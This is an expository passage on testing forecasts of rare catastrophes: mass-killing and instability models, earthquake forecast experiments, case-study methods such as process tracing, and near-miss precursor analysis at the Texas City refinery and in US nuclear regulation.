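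Hindsight could explain part of the drop in the model's performance after 2004, because Goldstone and colleagues had chosen the variables to fit the years before it. Hindsight less plausibly explains why the model did better in 1995–2004 than in earlier decades, because they also used data from those decades to choose the variables. Changing drivers and luck are more plausible explanations for that difference.

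Refitting the model every year only partly solves the problem. The data contain about a hundred old onsets and gain two or three new ones a year, so after a decade the coefficients still mostly reflect the old ones. An analyst could discard the older data, but would then have too few events to estimate seven coefficients. Refitting also cannot help if the model leaves out the new driver.

A decline is also hard to notice while it is happening. Suppose the model had caught 18 of 21 onsets in one decade and 13 of 21 in the next. Its sensitivity would have fallen from 86% to 62%, but a gap at least that large would arise about 16% of the time even if nothing had changed. A user might therefore rely on the model for ten more years before having strong grounds to doubt it.

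Bowlsby and colleagues also caution against treating predictive success as evidence for a theory. Goldstone and colleagues had concluded from their model's accuracy that political institutions matter more than economic conditions, and hoped that governments might reduce the risk of instability through reform. If the relationship between institutions and instability changes from decade to decade, ten years of accurate forecasts only weakly support either idea.

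### Forecasts of mass killing

The Early Warning Project has published a backtest of the model it used in 2020 to estimate each country's chance of a new mass killing within two years. The model is a logistic regression with elastic-net shrinkage, which selects from about 30 variables by dropping some altogether. This selection is part of the fitting, so the analyst can repeat it at each freeze date, which removes some of the hindsight that affected the Task Force's test. Some hindsight remains because people drew up the list of variables knowing the history.

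The Early Warning Project's *Accuracy of Our Forecasting Model* describes forecasts for 4,169 country-years since 1994, with 33 onsets. The 30 highest-ranked countries each year included 21 of the 33. A random list of 30 from about 160 countries would have included about six. The AUROC was 0.85, with a 95% interval of about 0.77 to 0.93 by a standard approximation. If users treat a risk of at least 4% as an alarm, precision is about 5%, or roughly twenty false alarms for every correct one. The precision estimate depends on only about 20 onsets, so its interval is roughly 3% to 8%.

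Three of the 12 missed onsets had no score because data on the country were missing. The Early Warning Project counts them as misses. This is the right choice for anyone who depends on the list, although leaving them out would raise the sensitivity to 70%.

The comparison with a crude benchmark is more troubling, because a rule that simply listed the countries with a mass killing in progress might have caught nearly as many onsets as the model did, with a list perhaps half as long. According to the project, 55% of the onsets, or about 18 of the 33, occurred where another mass killing was already under way, with a different perpetrator or a different group of victims. In recent years, about 15 countries at a time have had a mass killing in progress. This estimate of the rule's performance is rough, since some of the earlier killings may have begun too late for a forecaster to use. But the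 model's main advantage is probably in countries without a current mass killing, and a test restricted to those countries would be more informative than the overall AUROC.

The probabilities appear to have been too high. The average forecast was 8% for country-years followed by an onset and 3% for the rest, or about 3% overall. With 33 onsets, the observed two-year rate was at most about 1.6%. The more recent forecasts may be too low. The 2024–25 assessment gives an average two-year risk of 1.6% and describes this as similar to the historical rate of 1.4% a year, but 1.4% a year is about 2.8% over two years. The lower forecast could still be right if mass killings have become less common.

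The project also reports that the AUROC stayed "steady over time", ranging from 0.75 to 0.95 in windows of about five years. A window of that length contains only about six onsets, so the AUROC would vary by about 0.1 in either direction through chance alone. These figures are consistent with either stable performance or a moderate decline.

### The live record so far

Three mass killings began between the project's first forecast in 2015 and its 2020 analysis, two of them in countries on the top-30 list. All three began before the project overhauled its model in 2017, so they provide little evidence about the current version.

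Researchers have since recorded four more onsets up to the end of 2023. Ethiopia was in the top ten of the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killings 2019–2020* (2019), 13 months before fighting began in Tigray. Sudan was in the top ten of the Early Warning Project's *Countries at Risk for Mass Killing 2022–23* (2022), five months before the 2023 killings in Darfur. The model missed Burkina Faso. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum reports that the model ranked it 55th when respondents to a survey about 2020 ranked it first.

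The fourth, in Myanmar, is harder to score. The country ranked 17th on a list based on data up to the end of 2020, but the list came out after the military coup of February 2021 and the killings that followed. The ranking counts as a hit only if the test requires the data, rather than the forecast itself, to predate the event.

| Test | Onsets flagged | Share | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
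| Task Force, 1995–2004 | 18 of 21 | 86% | 64% to 97% |
| Task Force, onsets added later | 3 of 4 | 75% | 19% to 99% |
| Early Warning Project, backtest since 1994 | 21 of 33 | 64% | 45% to 80% |
| Early Warning Project, 2015 to 2020 analysis | 2 of 3 | 67% | 9% to 99% |
| Early Warning Project, all seven onsets, counting Myanmar as a hit | 5 of 7 | 71% | 29% to 96% |

The live record is consistent with the backtest, but because it contains only seven onsets, it is also consistent with a model half as good. To estimate the sensitivity to within ten percentage points, the project would need about 90 onsets, which would take 45 years at two a year.

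### Earthquakes and registered forecasts

Seismologists, who also forecast rare disasters, have gone further than political scientists in fixing the rules of a test beforehand. They made an early attempt at Parkfield, a small town on the San Andreas Fault in California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 had struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average every 22 years. In 1985 William Bakun and Allan Lindh of the US Geological Survey forecast the next for about 1988, and almost certainly before 1993. Scientists surrounded the fault with instruments. The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, with the expected size and location, but more than a decade late and without clear warning signs.

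The forecast was too precise because Bakun and Lindh had set aside the 1934 earthquake, which came about ten years too early for a regular cycle. A straight line fits the other five dates closely and predicts the next earthquake in 1988. With 1934 included, the intervals were about 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. If an analyst treats these as draws from a normal distribution and allows for having only five of them, the 95% range for the next interval is roughly zero to 44 years, or 1966 to 2010, which is too wide to be much use. The earthquake came after 38 years, in 2004, which was within this range but 16 years later than the line predicted.

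Because the forecast named a place, a size and a deadline, its failure was clear. But a single forecast reveals little about a method, so seismologists moved on to forecasting many earthquakes at once. In 2006 the Regional Earthquake Likelihood Models group began a five-year competition in California. This led to the Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), a network of testing centres in several countries.

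In the California competition, forecasters received a map of 7,682 cells, each about ten kilometres across. Before the competition began, they stated how many earthquakes of magnitude 4.95 or more they expected in each cell. The organisers chose in advance the earthquake catalogue and the tests they would use to judge the forecasts. In CSEP's later experiments, many forecasters submit their computer code and the testing centre runs it, so those forecasters cannot adjust a forecast after an earthquake.

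One of the tests, the N-test, checks only the total number of earthquakes. If a forecast expects λ earthquakes in all, and earthquakes occur independently, the chance of observing exactly n is

e^(−λ) λⁿ / n!

which statisticians call the Poisson distribution. The tester adds up these chances to find how likely a count at least as high as the real one would be, and how likely one at least as low. If either is below 2.5%, the forecast fails. California had 31 qualifying earthquakes in the five years, so a forecast passed if its expected total was between about 21 and 44.

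The N-test assumes that earthquakes occur independently, but Lee and colleagues, who analysed the results in 2011, linked 16 of the 31 earthquakes to a single large one in northern Mexico in April 2010. Without those 16, the count would have been 15, and only forecasts between about 8 and 25 would have passed. A forecast of 30 would therefore pass or fail depending on whether one large earthquake fell within the five years. Wars and financial crises also cluster, so an N-test of forecasts for them would have the same problem.

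A second kind of test compares two forecasts, A and B. For each earthquake that occurred, the tester takes the logarithm of the ratio of A's rate to B's rate in the cell where it occurred. The average of these logarithms, minus a correction if the two forecasts have different total numbers of earthquakes, is A's information gain per earthquake over B. Zechar and colleagues reported in 2013 that the best forecast in the California competition came from Helmstetter, Kagan and Jackson, who had mapped where small earthquakes occurred since 1981 and smoothed the pattern.

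Strader, Schneider and Schorlemmer later tested the California forecasts on the next five years, 2011 to 2015. Several forecasts that had passed the N-test in the first period predicted too many earthquakes in the second, but still predicted their locations well. Similarly, a conflict model's ranking of countries may stay useful for longer than its probabilities.

Forecasters of mass killing could adopt much of this procedure. The Early Warning Project already publishes its rankings, data and code, but it maintains the list of mass killings used to score those rankings. There is no sign that this has biased the results, and the project recorded the onset of a mass killing in Burkina Faso even though its model had ranked the country's risk low. The record would still be easier to trust if an outside group set the rules for classifying events in advance.

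Independent scoring would not produce more events. The 2024–25 assessment covers 168 countries with an average risk of 1.6%, or about 2.7 expected onsets. The forecast would pass the N-test, which compares the expected and observed totals, with any number of onsets from zero to six. Comparing two registered forecasts takes far fewer events than testing one alone. Suppose two models expect the same total, but the first gives twice the probability of the second to each country where a mass killing then begins. Seven onsets would favour the first model by 128 to 1.

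## Checking a model against individual cases

Even the 33 onsets in the Early Warning Project's backtest give only a rough idea of how often its model works. But historians, journalists and courts have documented many of those onsets in detail, and an analyst can use that evidence to check whether the model flagged a country for the right reasons.

### Testing a model on one catastrophe

The analyst first refits the model without the case, because an event that helped to set the coefficients raises its own score. This distortion is worst for surprising events, such as those that occurred without the warning sign. In the earlier table of 10 events and 100 non-events, 2 of the 82 cases without the sign were events, so a model fitted to all the data gives each of those cases a risk of 2.4%. If the analyst removes one of the two events and refits the model, that event's score falls to 1 in 81,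 or 1.2%, so about half of its original score came from the event itself. The score for an event that did show the sign falls only from 29% to 26%.

The analyst must also leave out the rest of the episode, including later years of the same war and any neighbouring countries drawn into it. To test a forecast, the analyst should also use only the information a forecaster would have had at the time, as in a backtest.

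The analyst then computes the country's score and its rank among all countries for each of the ten or so years before the event. Both are needed because a country's score can double while its rank stays the same, if risk doubles everywhere. The yearly scores also show whether there was any warning about timing. A score that has stayed at 15% for a decade identifies a vulnerable country but doesn't indicate in which year the event will happen.

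A score also needs a benchmark, such as a forecaster who knew only the base rate and would have given every country a risk of about 1.6% over two years. If the model gave 15% and the event occurred, the outcome favours the model over this forecaster by about 9 to 1. If the model gave only 0.5%, the same outcome favours the forecaster by about 3 to 1.

The last step is to check whether the mechanism the model assumes was at work. The analyst writes down the steps by which the predictors are supposed to lead to the event and looks for each one in the historical record. This matters most when one label covers several kinds of event. *Irregular Leadership Changes in 2014* (Beger, Dorff and Ward, 2014) forecasts the removal of leaders by any unlawful or unconventional means. Its 45 cases include Mali in 2012, where soldiers seized the presidential palace, and Romania in the same year, where the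 prime minister resigned after protests against austerity. Classic military coups made up 35% of the cases and mass protests 38%. If a model had flagged Mali because of street protests, its forecast would have counted as correct even though the mechanism it assumed was wrong.

Beger and colleagues made this kind of check easier by building separate models for themes such as protest and internal conflict and then combining them. They also estimated a country's underlying risk separately from the timing of the event. An analyst can therefore see which part of the forecast was high before a leader lost power.

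### Choosing which cases to study

A model's forecasts and the outcomes give four groups of cases, each of which raises a different question.

| | Event followed | No event followed |
|---|---|---|
| High score | Hit: did the event come about by the assumed route? | False alarm: was the score too high, did something prevent the event, or was it chance? |
| Low score | Miss: does the model lack a cause, or was a figure wrong? | Quiet case: were the assumed causes really absent? |

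In *Nested Analysis as a Mixed-Method Strategy for Comparative Research*, Lieberman (2005) proposes using statistical results to choose which cases to study. If the model fits well, the analyst studies cases it predicted well, to check that the assumed causes were at work. If it fits badly, she includes cases it got wrong, to find out what the model is missing. According to the political scientist Hertog, such studies are meant to detect problems such as measurement error, omitted variables and causes that differ between cases.

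*Case Selection Techniques in Case Study Research* (Seawright and Gerring, 2008) describes how to choose cases by calculating each one's residual, the gap between its predicted and actual values. A typical case has a small residual, and a deviant case has a large one. The paper's example is a regression of democracy on national income, with democracy scored from −10 to +10.

Residuals are a poor way to identify typical and deviant cases when the outcome is a rare yes-or-no event. If a country has a mass killing after a 15% forecast, its residual is 0.85, compared with 0.99 after a 1% forecast. A country that has no mass killing after a 25% forecast has a residual of only 0.25 in absolute value. By this measure every onset is deviant, and nearly all the typical cases are countries with a low forecast and no mass killing. Ranking onsets and non-onsets separately is better.

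Seawright and Gerring also recommend studying influential cases, which are those whose removal would change the model's coefficients most. Cook's distance, a standard measure of influence, depends on both a case's residual and its leverage. In the paper's example, Nepal had by far the most influence, although it was not among the eight countries furthest from their predicted values. The data for a case like Nepal deserve a careful check, whether or not the model predicted it well.

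Researchers disagree about whether to choose cases at random. Seawright and Gerring simulated a variable that ranges from 0 to 1 with a mean of 0.5. The means of random samples of five cases had a standard deviation of 0.128, compared with 0.009 for samples of 1,000. Seawright and Gerring concluded that a few cases drawn at random will often be unrepresentative. But Herron and Quinn (2016), in *A Careful Look at Modern Case Selection Methods*, tested nine methods in simulations and found that random selection was generally among the best for estimating causal effects, along with selecting influential cases and selecting diverse ones. A reasonable compromise is to decide how many cases to take from each of the four groups and draw them at random within each group.

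A random draw also prevents analysts from picking the most famous disasters. George and Bennett warn against choosing cases for being interesting or well documented, and advise asking the same questions of every case. An analyst who asks what set off the killing in Congo also has to ask whether a similar trigger occurred in a high-risk country where no such killing took place.

Not every miss means something is wrong with the model. Suppose 130 countries have low scores, each with a true risk of 0.5% over two years. An event will then occur in one of them about every three years, even though every forecast was right. A miss is more informative if the case study finds a cause that was visible beforehand but missing from the model.

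### Weighing the evidence within a case

Political scientists use the term process tracing for testing an explanation of one event against detailed evidence of how it unfolded. The evidence can be a diary, an order to troops or the sequence of events. What matters is how much more likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true than if it were false:

odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if true) / P(evidence if false)

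The likelihood ratio is the probability of a test result if an explanation is true, divided by its probability if the explanation is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. For example, if an analyst is 30% confident in an explanation, the odds are 3 to 7. She then applies a test that 95% of true explanations would pass, but so would 60% of false ones. If the explanation fails, the likelihood ratio is 5% divided by 40%, or 1/8. The odds fall to 3 to 56, and her confidence falls to about 5%. If it passes, her confidence rises only to about 40%.

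The political scientist Stephen Van Evera calls this a hoop test, because an explanation must pass it to remain plausible. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports an explanation, but failing one does little to weaken it. Suppose 20% of true explanations would leave a certain document behind, but only 1% of false ones would. Finding the document multiplies the odds by 20 and raises her confidence from 30% to about 90%. Not finding it lowers her confidence only slightly, since most true explanations leave no such document.

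Bennett, in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research, Spring 2014* (2014), describes passing a hoop test as necessary for accepting an explanation and passing a smoking-gun test as sufficient. A doubly decisive test can either confirm an explanation or rule it out, while a straw-in-the-wind test provides only weak evidence. The percentages in the table are invented, and each test starts from 30% confidence in the explanation.

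| Test | Chance of the evidence if true | If false | Confidence if found | If not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 39% | 22% |
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 90% | 26% |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 98% | 2% |

These tests differ by degree, and *A Set-Theoretic Approach to Bayesian Process Tracing* treats them as zones in a continuous space. The calculation is only as reliable as the percentages, which usually come from the analyst's judgement. If 5% of false explanations would leave the document behind, rather than 1%, finding it raises her confidence to only 63%. She should write down the percentages before looking for the evidence, and shouldn't count two witnesses who heard the same rumour as two pieces of evidence.

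Case studies can also change how much confidence to place in the model. *Mixing Methods* (Humphreys and Jacobs, 2015) develops a Bayesian method for learning from statistical and case evidence together. Suppose the assumed mechanism operates in 80% of onsets if the model's theory is right and in 30% if it is wrong. Finding the mechanism in one randomly chosen onset favours the theory by 2.7 to 1, and finding it in three out of three favours the theory by 19 to 1. Three well-chosen case studies can therefore be more informative about a mechanism than many more years of forecasts, if the analyst can reliably recognise the mechanism.

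### Congo in 1996 and 1998

The Early Warning Project put the risk of a new mass killing in the Democratic Republic of the Congo at about 15% for both 1996 and 1998, and new mass killings began in both years. The forecasts come from its backtest, so the model did not use the 1996 killings to estimate the risk for 1996. A risk of 15% is about five times the model's average and well above 4%, roughly the level needed to rank among the top 30 countries.

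The figure for each year is the average of the forecasts from the two years before, which hides any trend. For example, the average is 15% whether the forecasts rose from 10% to 20%, which would have been a useful warning of growing danger, or fell from 20% to 10%, which would have suggested that the danger was passing.

The model's strongest predictors include a history of mass killing, a large population, high infant mortality and ethnic fractionalisation, which is the division of a population into many ethnic groups. These conditions change slowly, which the Early Warning Project gives as a likely reason its model tends to identify dangerous periods of about five years rather than single years.

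The changes in Congo in the mid-1990s came largely from outside. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, more than a million Rwandans fled across the border, including many of the soldiers and militiamen responsible. These fighters used the refugee camps as bases for raids into Rwanda. In autumn 1996 Rwandan troops and Congolese rebels attacked the camps and killed many refugees over the following months. A second war began in 1998, when Congo's new president broke with the Rwandan government that had helped him take power.

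Suppose an analyst wants to test the explanation that mass killing would have begun in 1996 even without Rwanda's intervention. One hoop test is whether serious violence between local groups had already broken out. It had, in the eastern province of North Kivu in 1993, so the explanation passes but gains little support. The evidence that Rwanda drove the events of 1996 is stronger. Paul Kagame, then Rwanda's vice-president, acknowledged in a 1997 newspaper interview that his government had planned and led the campaign. He would have been very unlikely to say this if Rwanda's part had been minor.

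The model's predictors are still relevant, since a stronger state might have disarmed the militias or repelled the invasion. The model seems to have identified a country where an outside shock could do enormous damage, but it had no strong measure of the shock itself. Congo therefore supports the model's ranking more than its timing. The two hits are also closer to one success than two, because the second war grew out of the first.

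### Sierra Leone from 1994 to 2003

The model put the risk in Sierra Leone above 10% from 1994 until 2003, with a peak of 25%, but no new mass killing began. Before treating this as a false alarm, an analyst should check which events the project counts. It counts only the start of a new episode, not killings that continued an earlier one. Sierra Leone was in a civil war from 1991 to 2002, in which rebels killed and mutilated large numbers of civilians. The forecast was therefore wrong, at most, about a new onset, and a reader who took it as a warning of atrocities would not have been misled.

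Even on the project's definition, the quiet decade does not refute the forecasts, because a forecast of 25% implies a 75% chance that nothing will happen. One quiet period favours a base-rate forecast of 1.6% over a forecast of 25% by only 1.3 to 1 (0.984/0.75). Reaching 20 to 1 would take about 11 independent quiet periods.

The decade contains only five separate two-year periods. If the risk was 10% in each, the chance of no onset was 59%, and even if it was 25%, the chance was 24%. The decade therefore favours the base-rate forecaster by at most about 4 to 1, while Congo in 1996 alone favours the model by 9 to 1. This comparison is only an illustration, because the project chose both countries as examples, and a fair comparison would include every country.

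The Early Warning Project similarly points out that, under the model's forecasts, Sierra Leone was always more likely than not to avoid a new mass killing. This is correct, but the same defence applies to every forecast below 50%, so a single country where no mass killing began can't count heavily against the model. Testing a forecast of 25% requires many cases with similar scores. If 20 independent cases each had a 25% risk, mass killings should begin in about five of them, and the chance of none beginning would be 0.3%.

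### Somalia and Syria without scores

The model could not score three onsets, Somalia in 2007 and Syria in 2011 and 2012, so the procedure stops early for them. These misses show a weakness in the model's coverage but are not evidence for or against its theory.

Missing data could itself be a warning sign, since governments that are losing control tend to stop producing statistics. The Early Warning Project could not score 150 of its 4,169 country-years. Three of these had an onset, a rate of 2%, compared with about 0.7% for the rest. By chance alone, three or more of the 33 onsets would fall among the unscored country-years about 11% of the time, so the difference is only suggestive.

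An analyst can still check whether the missing figures would have mattered. Suppose the known predictors give a country log-odds of −3.5 and the missing one could plausibly add or subtract up to 1.2. The risk then lies between 0.9% and 9.1%. This range spans the 4% threshold, so whether the country counts as a hit or a miss depends on the missing figure. If the whole range lay above 4%, the country would have belonged on the list whatever the missing figure was. The analyst has to set the plausible range using information available before the event. Otherwise the outcome can leak into the score, as it did in the civil war studies that Kapoor and Narayanan corrected.

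Experts can also fill the gap. In *A new project wants to forecast mass killings before they happen* (The Monkey Cage, 2015), Jay Ulfelder, then one of the project's leaders, explained that most of the model's data arrived once a year and several months late. The project therefore also asked a pool of experts for probabilities, which they could revise at any time and base on information that no dataset covered. The pool did not exist in 2011, so nobody can know what it would have forecast for Syria. The project says it now has enough data to score every country within its scope.

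### Knowing how the story ended

Everyone who studies a past catastrophe knows that it happened, and this knowledge affects how they interpret the evidence. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this effect in 1975 by giving people an account of a little-known war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and telling some of them how it had ended. Those told an outcome judged it more likely than those who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They also judged the details that fitted the outcome to be more relevant.

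Hindsight bias is a particular problem for process tracing. An analyst who knows that war came to Congo in 1996 may decide that the refugee camps made it almost inevitable, and then assign percentages that make weak evidence look conclusive. As a precaution, someone else can prepare the case files, ending each on the date of the forecast and mixing cases that led to disaster with cases that did not. The analyst then estimates the risk without knowing which are which. This works for obscure cases, but most experts would recognise Syria in early 2011.

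### Studying only the disasters

If food prices rose before 9 of 10 wars but also rose in 90% of peaceful years, the odds ratio is 1 and rising prices don't help predict war. Finding this out requires data on peaceful years as well as wars. In 1990 the political scientist Barbara Geddes criticised research that selected cases by their outcome. Studies of fast-growing Asian economies had suggested that suppressing trade unions helped growth, but she found little sign of this in a wider set of developing countries.

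Seawright and Gerring respond that studying extreme cases is legitimate as long as the analyst keeps comparing them with the full range of other cases. They regard it as a way to find possible causes, which the analyst must then test by other methods.

Studying only cases that ended in disaster can create a false pattern, even in a system that was not getting worse. Ecologists look for warning signs that a lake, reef or animal population is approaching a tipping point. In theory, such a system recovers more slowly from each small disturbance, so its fluctuations grow larger (higher variance) and each measurement resembles the previous one more closely (higher autocorrelation).

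Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations under constant conditions, so none was approaching a tipping point. Some still collapsed because of random fluctuations. In the period before these collapses, the usual warning signals appeared more often than expected in a stable system. A researcher who studied only the collapsed populations would have wrongly concluded that the signals had detected deteriorating conditions.

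The title refers to a mistake prosecutors can make in court, which is to confuse the chance of the evidence given innocence with the chance of innocence given the evidence. Here the mistake is to treat the chance of a signal given a collapse as the chance of a collapse given a signal.

A signal that tends to come before chance collapses may still be useful, whatever its cause, if people can respond quickly enough. The follow-up, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), argues that large changes due to chance alone must happen fast, so any signal that accompanies them must be fast too.

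Real records have the same problem. In *Learning from the past*, Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2024) examined 12 abrupt changes, including losses of oxygen in the Mediterranean, the ends of ice ages and declines in building by Pueblo societies in what is now the American Southwest. Variance rose before nine of the 12 and autocorrelation before seven. If rises and falls were equally likely, nine or more rises would occur about 7% of the time and seven or more about 39%. The simulations suggest that rises may be more common than falls before a chance collapse, which would make these results even weaker evidence.

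Ma and colleagues recognised that such counts don't measure false alarms, so they also tested the signals on stretches of data far from any transition. This is an improvement, but those stretches came from systems that later changed abruptly, so the test doesn't show how often the signals appear in systems that never change abruptly.

### Explaining away each miss

An analyst who looks hard enough at a case the model missed will nearly always find something unusual about it. If she adds a variable for each of 12 missed cases, the model will fit all 12 but probably forecast worse than before. Seawright and Gerring advise turning the explanation for a deviant case into a general claim and testing it on other cases.

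Congo is a good example, even though the model predicted it correctly. The obvious variable to add is a large influx of refugees from a neighbouring genocide, but Tanzania also took in hundreds of thousands of Rwandans in 1994, and no mass killing followed there. The variable might need to measure whether armed groups controlled the camps, which is harder to do for every country and year. Each such refinement also makes the variable fit Congo more closely and leaves fewer other cases to test it on.

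Before opening a case file, the analyst should decide which findings would count against the model. She should scrutinize hits as closely as misses. If she finds a convincing reason for a miss, she can use it to build the next version of the model, but the miss stays in the current version's record.

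## Near misses and smaller accidents as evidence

Most catastrophes need several things to go wrong at once, and each of those things goes wrong on its own far more often. *The Accident Precursors Project* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) describes near misses as fragments of an accident that people can observe without the accident itself. An analyst who wants to use them to estimate the risk of a catastrophe relies on a simple product:

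rate of catastrophe = rate of near misses × chance that a near miss becomes a catastrophe

If a plant has two near misses a year and one in 10,000 would become a catastrophe, the annual risk is 1 in 5,000. The plant can estimate its near-miss rate from a few years of records. But the 1 in 10,000 figure has to come from a model or from judgement, because nobody has observed enough near misses to measure it. The calculation also assumes that the near misses share the catastrophe's causes, and it leaves out catastrophes that begin in other ways.

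### Injury rates at Texas City

In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an engineer at an American insurance company, claimed that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. Many safety managers concluded that reducing small accidents would reduce large ones in proportion.

On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people and injured about 180. Workers restarting a unit had overfilled a tower with flammable liquid, which escaped through a vent stack, formed a cloud of vapour and ignited. A panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, examined BP's five US refineries and reported in 2007. It found that BP had gained false confidence by treating improving personal-injury rates as a sign of good process safety, meaning control over the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases.

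For example, suppose a refinery has 100 injuries a year, of which 98 are falls, cuts and strains and two come from leaks or fires. A safety campaign then halves the falls, cuts and strains, while injuries from leaks and fires double. The total drops from 100 to 53, so managers see a 47% improvement even though the risk of an explosion has probably risen.

Texas City had more relevant near misses. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigated the explosion, found eight serious releases from the same vent system between 1994 and 2004, six of which formed a vapour cloud at or near ground level. A cloud that doesn't ignite injures nobody, so it doesn't affect the injury rate. The Baker panel recommended that BP develop separate indicators for process safety.

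### How the nuclear programme scores an event

The most developed system for learning from near misses is the Accident Sequence Precursor programme of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It tracks precursors, the NRC's term for near misses that could have led to severe damage to a reactor's core. The NRC started the programme in 1979, shortly after the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted.

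The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes two kinds of score. If something has disturbed the reactor, such as a loss of power from the grid, analysts calculate the chance of core damage given that disturbance. If inspectors find broken safety equipment before it was needed, analysts calculate how much the fault raised the chance of core damage while it lasted. Both calculations use a computer model of that plant, which breaks an accident into steps and gives each a probability. The analyst marks the broken equipment as failed, keeps the ordinary failure rates for most of the rest, and allows for repairs the operators might have made.

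An event generally counts as a precursor if its score is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. Some plants have a higher threshold for disturbances. A transformer fire at the Waterford plant in March 2024 scored six in a million and did not count as a precursor, while a loss of grid power at South Texas that July scored four in a million and did. The number of precursors in a year therefore depends partly on the rules for counting them.

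Analysts also look for outages that overlap. If a diesel generator fails its monthly test, it may have been unusable for the whole month, and its twin may have been out for maintenance for five of those days. Those five days would have been much more dangerous than the rest, but analysts would miss this if they reviewed each outage separately.

In 2024 nuclear plants filed 165 event reports, according to the NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025). An initial screening removed 141, and nine of the remaining 24 proved to be precursors. An inspection found a tenth at a plant that had filed no report.

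### Counting the same accident twice

The NRC tracks risk across the whole industry by adding up the scores for a year and dividing by the number of reactor-years (one reactor operating for one year). Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) explain the reasoning in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. The expected number of core-damage accidents is the sum, over every possible starting condition, of the chance that the condition arises times the chance that it then leads to core damage. An analyst can approximate this sum by taking only the conditions that did arise and adding up the chance that each would lead to core damage.

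An invented example shows how the calculation works and what is wrong with it. Suppose that 100 reactors run for a year, and that core damage occurs only if grid power fails while the backup generator is broken. Grid power fails 10 times, or 0.1 times per reactor-year. Inspectors find five broken generators, each of which had been out of action for 0.2 years. Generators were therefore unavailable for one of the 100 reactor-years, or 1% of the time.

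| Precursor | Number | Score of each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power failed | 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Backup generator broken for 0.2 years | 5 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Total | | | 0.20 |

Each power failure scores 0.01 because the generator had a 1% chance of being broken at the time. Each broken generator scores 0.02 because grid power had about a 2% chance of failing during the 0.2 years it was broken. Dividing the total by 100 reactor-years gives a core-damage rate of 0.002 per reactor-year. But the true rate is the rate of power failures times the chance of a broken generator, 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. The estimate is twice as high because it counts the same accident once as a power failure and again as a broken generator. An accident that needs three separate failures can be counted three times.

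Johnson and Rasmuson (1996), in *The US NRC's accident sequence precursor program*, show mathematically that the sum overestimates the accident rate, and propose a Bayesian alternative that uses the successes of safety equipment as well as its failures. Other statisticians have proposed corrections too. *Core damage frequency estimation using accident sequence precursor data*, a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, compares the simple sum with three of them on data from 1990 to 1993. The true accident rate is unknown, so the comparison shows how far the methods differ but not which is closest to it.

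Double counting matters less to someone who only wants to know whether risk is rising. If the sum is always about twice the true risk, it still halves when the risk halves. The NRC now uses the yearly figure mainly to track trends, but its methods have changed many times. Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, describes successive new plant models and screening rules, and concludes that it would be wrong to read overall risk trends from the reports published up to then.

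### A dispute over a factor of thirty

The first precursor study covered 1969 to 1979. Its analysts reviewed about 19,400 event reports, found 169 precursors, and estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 core-damage accidents per 1,000 reactor-years. The nuclear industry's safety institute replied that this estimate was 30 times too high.

*Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program* (Minogue, 1983) recounts the dispute from the NRC's side. The institute objected that the study's accident models did not match real equipment and gave operators too little credit for improvising. Both are fair criticisms of the conditional probabilities. But the institute also added reactor-years up to 1982 without adding the precursors from those years, which lowers the estimate even if reactors had not become safer. It also counted repairs made after the accidents as reducing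 the risk, so its figure is closer to a forecast than to an estimate of the risk in the 1970s.

Minogue, who directed the NRC's research office, considered the ranking of events the most reliable result and the core-damage rate the least reliable. Probabilities for steps further from anything observed depend more on calculation. Even the failure rate of one emergency cooling system was estimated from only eight events.

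After the reviews, the study's contractors lowered their estimate slightly, to between 1.3 and 3.5 per 1,000 reactor-years. Plants' published risk assessments averaged about 0.3. Minogue considered the two figures consistent if one left out the three worst events, including Three Mile Island, because plants had since fixed their causes. That may be reasonable for those events, but removing the worst events from every record because their causes were fixed would make the risk look low whatever its true level.

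It is also unclear how to score an accident that happened. The NRC gave Three Mile Island a score of 1. Wheatley and colleagues object that the valve that stuck open could have closed, so the same circumstances would not always have led to core damage. The score depends on how much of the history the analyst takes as given. It is 1 if she takes the stuck valve and everything after it as given, and much lower if she takes only the initial loss of cooling water as given.

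Later experience provides a rough check. Sattison gives 2.3 per 1,000 reactor-years as the estimate for 1969 to 1979 and 0.16 for 1980 to 1981. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years without another core-damage accident. At the earlier rate, we would expect about nine, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 10,000. Either reactors became much safer or the early estimate was much too high, but we cannot tell which from this record. We also cannot use it to distinguish between the lower estimates, because the chance of no accidents over this period is 67% at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year and 96% at 1 in 100,000.

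### A few events carry most of the risk

Precursors are more common than accidents, but the sum of their scores still depends on very few of them. The plants had 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024, and the NRC attributes about 65% of the total risk to two of them. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2018 Annual Report* (2019) covers 292 precursors over 20 years, and one of them accounts for about 24% of the risk. That precursor, the badly deteriorated reactor vessel lid discovered at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 2002, scored six in a thousand. A year with such an event looks many times more dangerous than a year without one, even if nothing has changed at the other plants.

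A sudden rise in recorded near misses may also only mean that people have started looking for them, since a fault can exist for years before anyone finds it. Of the 90 precursors from 2009 to 2018 that involved broken or degraded equipment, 23 had existed for at least ten years, and nine dated from the plant's construction.

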